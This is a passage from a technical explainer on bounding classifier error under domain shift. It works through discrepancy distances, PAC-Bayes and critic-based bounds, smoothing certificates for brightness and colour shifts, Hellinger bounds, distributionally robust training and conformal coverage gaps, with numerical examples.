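where 1 − δ is the confidence level. Linear classifiers on 2,048 features have v = 2,049. With 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 8. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 550 million photographs from each domain.

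The 0–1 loss isn't essential to this approach. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy distance for arbitrary losses:

disc(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_P[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))] − E_Q[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))]|.

For the 0–1 loss, this is half the HΔH divergence. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) also notes that for this loss it coincides with an older distance defined by a family of events.

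With some losses, we can compute the discrepancy exactly. Suppose h and h′ are linear functions with weight vectors of length at most Λ, and the loss is the squared difference between them. The difference between their weights can be any vector u of length at most 2Λ, and the expected loss is the average of (u · x)². If S_P and S_Q are the matrices of average products between pairs of inputs in the two domains, then

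disc(P, Q) = 4Λ² · (spectral norm of S_P − S_Q).

The distance between two domains with the same average products is therefore 0, even if TV is 1. This is reasonable, because the expected loss between any two of these functions is the same in both domains.

### Whether anyone can compute the bounds for a neural network

For neural networks, the maximum over pairs of classifiers is usually intractable to compute. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that an approximate search underestimates this maximum, so it gives a lower bound on the distance, but a guarantee requires an upper bound.

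Of the 25 bounds they reviewed, 22 contain a term that can't be determined from unlabelled target data, even under covariate shift and overlap (the assumption that every possible target input is also possible in the source). This term is usually λ or something similar. Two of the other three bounds use measures of the complexity of the set of classifiers that are intractable for neural networks. Germain and co-authors published the remaining bound in 2016.

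This bound uses PAC-Bayes analysis, which applies to a network with random weights. Its allowance for learning from m examples depends on the relative entropy between the distribution of the weights after training and a reference distribution (the prior) chosen without those examples. A standard version with no domain shift is

expected error ≤ 2 · training error + 2 · (relative entropy + log(1/δ))/m.

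With m = 50,000, a relative entropy of 25,000 makes the bound vacuous, while 250 adds only about 0.01. A network's weights move far from a random starting point during training, so the relative entropy is usually large. Breitholtz and Johansson reduced it by training for one epoch (one pass over the data) on part of the source data and centring the prior on the resulting weights. They then trained for five more epochs on all the source data and computed the bound on the part they hadn't used for the prior.

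Of the four bounds they computed, the tightest that had no term requiring target labels was one they had adapted to PAC-Bayes themselves. It used importance weighting, which weights the loss on each source photograph by q/p. Under covariate shift and overlap, the weighted average loss on the source equals the expected loss on the target, so the bound needs no separate distance term.

However, large weights increase the sampling error. If one kind of photograph is ten times as common in the target as in the source, each source example of it counts ten times. Guaranteeing the same precision with Hoeffding's inequality may then take 100 times as many photographs. If no forest photograph could also be a road photograph, reweighting can't work because the source contains no examples of target photographs.

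### One model and one critic

Rosenfeld and Garg avoid the search over pairs by fixing one of the classifiers as the model h that someone wants to use. The disagreement discrepancy between h and another classifier h′ is

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′).

If h′ were the correct labelling rule y*, h's disagreement with it would be h's error. The target error is therefore exactly the source error plus Δ(h, y*).

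Nobody knows y* on the road photographs, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic h′ to agree with h in forests and disagree with it on roads. They assume that Δ(h, h′) is at least as large as Δ(h, y*), which gives

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + sampling allowance.

For example, suppose the dog classifier has a 5% error in forests, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of forest photographs and 12% of road photographs. The discrepancy is 10 points. With 10,000 held-out photographs from each domain and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 points, so the limit on the road error is 18.4%. The allowance is much smaller than the one for the HΔH divergence because we test only one critic, on photographs not used to train it.

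The assumption about the critic explains the word "almost" in the paper's title. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is plausible because nobody chose the correct labels to make this classifier fail. If every simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, the error can be high only if the true rule is complicated. They use linear critics on the network's features or scores, and cite evidence that such functions can often classify shifted data well.

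They also identify domain-adversarial training as a case where the assumption is likely to fail. Suppose we guess that the domain is "road" whenever h and the critic disagree, and "forest" otherwise. This domain classifier has accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. Domain-adversarial training makes it hard to tell the domains apart using the features, so it also keeps Δ small for every available critic. The correct labels may still change just as much.

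Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets and compared it with several estimates of accuracy. In this table, a prediction is valid if the true error is no higher than predicted:

| Method | Average miss, ordinary training | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
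| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 points | 26% | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

The critics that use only the scores can disagree with the model in fewer ways, so their bounds are tighter but more likely to be wrong. An average miss of 15 points is still large for a model with 5% error, but the bounds were not vacuous, even for shifts that lowered accuracy by up to 70%. Some of the slack came from small samples. A few target sets had only 68 images, so the sampling allowance alone was at least 18 points.

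Another way to tighten the bound is to keep the critic from disagreeing with the model where the source labels already provide evidence. If some road photographs look like forest photographs, a critic that disagrees with an accurate model on those photographs is implausible. *ODD* (2025) trains critics that agree more with the model where the domains overlap. On artificial two-dimensional data, this produced a more plausible critic, which tightened the bound.

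### A critic that disagrees too little

A critic's disagreement on each example jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can't maximise it directly, and Rosenfeld and Garg use smooth losses instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, published in December 2025, proves that with more than two labels, even optimising these losses perfectly can miss the critic with the largest discrepancy. The computed bound is then too low.

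The problem arises for photographs that can occur in both domains. Suppose there are ten labels and the critic scores them all equally. Raising the score of the model's label then lowers the agreement loss at a rate of 0.9 and raises the disagreement loss at a rate of 0.5. If a photograph has probability p in the source and q in the target, training pushes the critic to agree with the model when 0.9p > 0.5q, or when p is more than about 0.56q. But to maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree whenever q > p. If a kind of photograph makes up 6% of the source and 10% of the target, the critic wrongly agrees on it, and the discrepancy is 4 percentage points too low.

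The proposed replacement for the disagreement loss is

−log(1 − σ),

where σ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's label. The best σ is then p/(p + q), which is below ½ exactly when q > p. The paper claims that this makes the search consistent for any number of labels.

As stated, the claim doesn't quite hold, because the loss doesn't determine how the critic divides the remaining probability. In the example, the best σ is 0.375. If the rest is split equally among the other nine labels, each gets about 0.07, so the critic still predicts the model's label and the discrepancy is still 4 points too low. A simple fix would be for the critic to predict its most likely label other than the model's whenever σ is below ½.

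The new loss worked better in experiments. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. The researchers also altered some target images to make the bound fail. Compared with two earlier losses, the new one found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in all cases when half were altered.

The bounds also failed less often with the new loss at most confidence levels, but when the permitted failure rate was low, they still failed more often than permitted. The tests included domain-adversarial models, for which the assumption about the critic is least plausible, and a better loss can't make that assumption true.

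## Guarantees for small shifts and shifts of a known kind

The earth mover's bound is too loose to be useful for forests and roads because most of the 150,528 pixel values differ and a network can be very sensitive to some of these differences. Sometimes we know that a shift is much simpler. If a new camera only changes the exposure, one number describes the change to each photograph. We can measure distance in that number, and add noise to it so that the loss changes slowly with exposure.

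### A shift in brightness

Suppose we change a photograph's brightness by multiplying every pixel value by 2^θ, so that θ = 0.1 makes it about 7% brighter and θ = 1 doubles its brightness. We define the distance between two photographs as |θ| if this change turns one into the other, and as infinite if no θ does. If a new forest camera changes the brightness of each photograph by some θ, and |θ| averages 0.1, then W1 between the old and new distributions of photographs is at most 0.1.

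*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* adds random noise to the parameter. Before classifying a photograph, we change its brightness by a random amount δ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let ℓ_σ(x) be the average loss on photograph x over this noise.

For two photographs a distance t apart, the noisy brightnesses have the same normal distribution except that the means differ by t. The total variation distance between them is 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1. By the total variation bound, for a loss between 0 and 1,

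|ℓ_σ(x) − ℓ_σ(x′)| ≤ 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1.

The right-hand side rises fastest at t = 0, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the averaged loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4/σ. The curve also flattens as t grows. Averaging over a transport plan therefore gives

loss gap ≤ 2Φ(W1/2σ) − 1.

With σ = 0.5 and W1 = 0.1, this is 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or about 0.08. If the noisy classifier gets 5% of images wrong with the old camera, it gets at most 13% wrong with the new one. This bound holds for the 0–1 loss and any network. Measured in pixels, the same change would move a typical photograph by about 14. L can be at least 0.33, as in the hog example, so L · W1 would be at least 4.6.

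More noise gives a tighter bound:

| Average change in brightness | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

But the bound applies to the noisy classifier, which may make more mistakes on the source data. With σ = 2, the noise often makes photographs four times brighter or darker.

The makers can measure this shift without labels by photographing 1,000 scenes with both cameras. If the changes never exceed 1 and average 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average below 0.14 with 95% confidence, and the bound becomes 0.11. If 2% of the new photographs also have rain on the lens, their distance is infinite, so we have to allow for an error on each of them, which adds 0.02 to the bound.

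The paper calls this covariate shift, but it assumes that each photograph keeps its label when the camera changes it. The transport plan then pairs only photographs with the same label, so we don't need the constant K for how fast label probabilities change.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The proof requires that changing a photograph by θ₁ and then by θ₂ is the same as changing it by θ₁ + θ₂. Brightening a photograph can violate this, because once the sky has turned white, darkening it won't bring back the clouds. Rotation has a similar problem, since the corners leave the frame. For colour, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* avoids the problem by rescaling each image so that its largest value is 1.

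In tests of a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was a lower confidence limit on the noisy network's source accuracy minus the largest drop that the theorem allows. Computing it took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence.

The parameter for a change of colour balance has one number each for red, green and blue. One experiment used noise with σ = 10. Doubling the red values is a shift of length 1, so at this noise level it can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. However, noise this strong usually makes one colour channel so much brighter than the other two that the network gets little information from them.

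They also showed the network just one colour channel, chosen at random and rescaled. A change of colour balance has no effect on this input, so the certified accuracy was 87.1% for a colour shift of any size. For hue, they rotated the colours of each image by a random angle around the colour wheel. If every angle is equally likely, a further rotation makes no difference, so the certified accuracy was 87.9% for a hue shift of any size.

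For brightness and saturation shifts, noise drawn uniformly between 0 and a limits the fall in accuracy to W1/a, where W1 is the earth mover's distance. With a = 12, a shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points. The proof covers only non-negative parameters.

The researchers compared these guarantees with the measured accuracy of two networks, one trained with noise and one without, both tested without added noise. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of the network trained without noise. It was fairly close to that of the network trained with noise, and almost the same for hue. The tested shifts were random, so a deliberately chosen shift could have lowered the measured accuracy further.

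The theorem also works with noise added to the pixel values themselves, which is useful against adversarial changes. W1 is then at most the average size of the changes, even if the attacker changes only the images that are easiest to misclassify. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was far above the accuracy of an undefended network under attack. But to get a bound of 0.08 for forests and roads, where W1 is about 104, σ would have to be 520, while pixel values run from 0 to 1.

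### Bounds that use the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, also avoid the network's Lipschitz constant, but without adding noise. They use only M, the mean and variance of the loss on source data, and the Hellinger distance H between P and Q, where

H² = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)² = 1 − ∫ √(p · q).

H is 0 if P and Q are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

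For the error rate, their bound has a simple geometric proof. Treat √p and √q as vectors, which have length 1 because the densities integrate to 1. The angle α between them satisfies cos α = 1 − H². Now consider all the functions that are 0 on every photograph the classifier gets wrong. The angle β between √p and the nearest such function satisfies sin²β = R_P, the source error. The angle for √q can be at most α + β, so

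R_Q ≤ sin²(α + β),

provided that α + β is at most 90°. Beyond that, the bound is 100%. Weber and colleagues derive the same limit algebraically, in a form that works for any loss between 0 and M.

If we know only H, the total variation distance could be as large as sin α. For a classifier with a 5% source error, the two limits are:

| H | α | Limit from H and source error | Limit from TV = sin α |
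|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.1° | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.1° | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.2 | 16.3° | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| 0.5 | 41.4° | 66.0% | 71.1% |

The variance matters because a shift that only makes some photographs more common can't change the average much if every photograph has nearly the same loss. If M = 1, H = 0.1 and the mean loss is 0.1, the target loss is at most 0.146 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and at most 0.200 when it is 0.3.

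This helps very little with ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The domain classifier's 81.8% accuracy implies that sin α is at least 0.636. For a model with a 20% error on ImageNet, the Hellinger bound on its ImageNetV2 error is therefore at least 84%, the same as the total variation bound. Even the earlier example of a faint brightness change, which shifts every pixel value by 0.01 standard deviations, gives H = 0.92, and the bound is then vacuous for a model with a 5% source error.

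Weber and colleagues computed bounds for an EfficientNet-B7 network on ImageNet, and for other networks on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of this kind. It is non-vacuous for a chosen range of H, but any particular real shift may fall outside that range.

A finite sample can't give an upper limit on total variation without further assumptions, so it can't give one on H either, because any upper limit on H also limits total variation. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating H is largely an open problem. H is easy to calculate only for special shifts, such as a change in how common each label is. They generated 100,000 random changes of this kind for CIFAR-10 and a collection of Yelp reviews. The bounds held, but there was a clear gap between them and the actual errors.

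Part of that gap arises because the bound covers every shift with the same H. Suppose the share of photographs with dogs falls from 50% to 40% and nothing else changes. For a 5% source error, the Hellinger bound is 10.3%. But the error rate within each label stays the same. Photographs without dogs make up half the source, so their error rate is at most 10%, and the target error is therefore at most 6%. If we knew the source error rate for each label, we could calculate the target error exactly.

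Another test used handwritten digits. In the source, digits from 0 to 4 were green and the rest were red, and in the target a share of the digits had their colours swapped. A classifier that relies entirely on colour gets every source digit right and every swapped digit wrong. If 10% are swapped, its target error is 10%, and the Hellinger bound is also 10%. The total variation distance is 0.1, so M · TV gives the same bound. If the source error were 1%, M · TV would give a bound of 11%, while the Hellinger bound would be 16.8%.

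Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger bound with two earlier bounds based on the earth mover's distance. One uses the network's Lipschitz constant, and the other uses that of its gradients. The data came from a mixture of normal distributions, and the shift moved every point by the same vector, so they could calculate both the Hellinger and earth mover's distances. Both earlier bounds became looser for wider or deeper networks, and the one based on gradients quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. The Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network's size. This is good evidence that removing the Lipschitz constant helps when the Hellinger distance is small and known, but that is rarely the case for photographs.

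### Training for the worst case within a radius

So far we have looked for a bound on the loss of a fixed model under a fixed shift. Distributionally robust optimisation uses the same inequality to train a model, by minimising the worst-case loss over all Q with W1(P, Q) ≤ ϱ. Ordinary training minimises only the average loss on the training sample.

For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the worst case is at most R_P + Lϱ. It can be lower, as in the example with grass, gravel and tarmac, where the losses were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, the source probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and neighbouring kinds of ground were 1 apart. Suppose ϱ = 0.6. Moving all the gravel to tarmac uses 0.4 of this and raises the expected loss by 0.08, the largest increase per unit of distance. The remaining 0.2 is enough to move a probability of 0.1 from grass to tarmac, which adds 0.025. The worst-case loss is therefore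 0.095 + 0.105 = 0.2, compared with 0.215 from the Lipschitz bound and 0.17 on the actual target.

For real models, searching over all distributions is impractical. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, start from an equivalent problem that looks for the best price λ per unit of distance:

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of (λϱ + E_P[max over x′ of (ℓ(x′) − λ · d(x, x′))]).

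If λ = L, moving an input never raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved, so the expression equals R_P + Lϱ. A smaller λ can give a smaller total. In the example, the best λ is 0.125, and the total is 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.2, as before.

Finding the worst x′ for each training example is still difficult, so Villuendas and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth average over random inputs near the example. They tested this on routing traffic and choosing a cheap network of connections. Results on new data were worse than predicted with ordinary training and better than predicted with the robust method. Their analysis uses roughly the squared distance as the cost. If the cost is exactly the squared distance, a radius of ϱ allows an average movement of √ϱ, and the worst increase is L√ϱ instead of Lϱ.

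*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* points out that most existing guarantees, like Gao's, require ϱ to shrink to 0 as the sample grows, so they address overfitting, not domain shift. To protect against a lasting change of domain, we have to keep ϱ about as large as the change we expect.

A radius large enough to cover the shift from forests to roads would be about 104 in pixel units. Suppose half the photographs contain a dog that fills a fifth of the frame. The opponent could paint out every dog and paint one into each photograph that had none, leaving the labels unchanged. This moves each photograph by only about 52, which is within the radius. If the altered photographs look like ordinary ones, a classifier with error e on the originals has error 1 − e on the altered ones. One of these errors is at least 50%, so every classifier's worst-case error is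 at least that of a coin toss, and the worst case gives no reason to prefer a good classifier.

### Robust and ordinary training compared

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, published in August 2026, bounds how much worse a trained model does on the target than the best available model. It also covers robust satisficing, where we choose an acceptable loss τ and look for a model whose loss on any distribution exceeds τ by at most k times the distance from the source, with k as small as possible. Each bound has a term for the shift:

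| Training method | Term for the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L · W1 | None |
| Distributionally robust | L · max(0, W1 − ϱ) | Grows with ϱ |
| Robust satisficing | k · W1 | Grows with τ |

(The paper writes the second term as L times the distance from Q to the nearest distribution inside the radius. Mixing P and Q in the right proportions gives a distribution that is only W1 − ϱ away from Q.)

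Suppose L = 0.02 and W1 = 3. A radius of 2 lowers the shift term from 0.06 to 0.02, so if the other terms are equal, robust training gives the better bound only when its penalty is below 0.04. The other terms include sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n, and the difference between the lowest losses achievable on the source and on the target.

The paper gives an example in which the loss under ordinary training grows in proportion to W1, so the shift term is sometimes necessary. But a robust method with a lower upper bound won't necessarily do better on a particular target.

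Which method has the better bound depends on what we know about the shift. If we know its size but not its direction, we can use the size as the radius, which favours distributionally robust optimisation. If we know the direction but greatly underestimate the size, robust satisficing can be better. In a simulated network of warehouses where demand rises by an uncertain amount, robust satisficing had lower costs when early orders were cheap and the estimate of the rise was far too low. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and reversed once the estimate was too high.

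### How often a prediction interval is right

The earth mover's distance is also easier to use when the quantity that shifts is a single number, such as the size of a model's error. Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's numerical prediction, such as the speed of traffic. To choose the width, we measure the model's absolute errors on labelled calibration data and find the threshold s that 90% of them don't exceed. The interval extends s on either side of the prediction. Its coverage, the probability that it contains the true value, is about 90% if new data comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

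After a shift, the coverage may differ from 90%, and the difference is called the coverage gap. This is the loss gap for a loss that is 1 when the error exceeds s and 0 otherwise, so it is at most the total variation distance between the error distributions before and after the shift. The earth mover's bound doesn't apply directly, because this loss jumps at s.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use a bound that works if the calibration errors have a probability density of at most B:

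coverage gap ≤ √(2B · W1).

We can see why by replacing the jump with a ramp of width w. The ramp has slope 1/w, so its average changes by at most W1/w. Replacing the jump changes the calibration average by at most Bw/2. The sum of these two terms is smallest when w = √(2W1/B), which gives the bound.

Even a very small W1 can allow a large loss of coverage. Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 km/h, so that B = 0.5. If W1 is 0.01 km/h, the bound is 0.1, and coverage could fall from 90% to 80%. This can happen if the 10% of errors just below s move to just above it. They move 0.1 km/h on average, so W1 is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 km/h.

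Xu and colleagues prefer W1 to total variation because total variation ignores where the two distributions differ. They tested this on six datasets by ranking shifted test sets by each distance and comparing the order with the average coverage gap:

| Dataset | Rank correlation, W1 | Rank correlation, TV |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from aircraft wings | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Traffic speed, PeMSD4 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
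| Traffic speed, PeMSD8 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Traffic speed, Seattle | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Epidemics, US states | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Epidemics, Japanese prefectures | 0.57 | 0.37 |

W1 ranked the shifts better on five of the six, though on the wing data the correlations varied so much between trials that the difference may be due to chance. The correlations don't measure how tight the bound is.

Computing the errors on a new domain requires labels. Xu and colleagues get around this by assuming that the test data is an unknown mixture of several training domains, all of which have labels. They weight the calibration data to correct for differences in the inputs, and train the model to keep the distributions of its errors close together. (They also bound W1 between the errors by distances between the inputs and between the labels, but that bound again contains a Lipschitz constant of the model.)

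Their method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2 percentage points on average across target coverages from 10% to 90%. Its intervals were 37% smaller than those of a method that guarantees coverage for every mixture of the training domains. Standard conformal prediction gave even smaller intervals, but its coverage was farther from the target.
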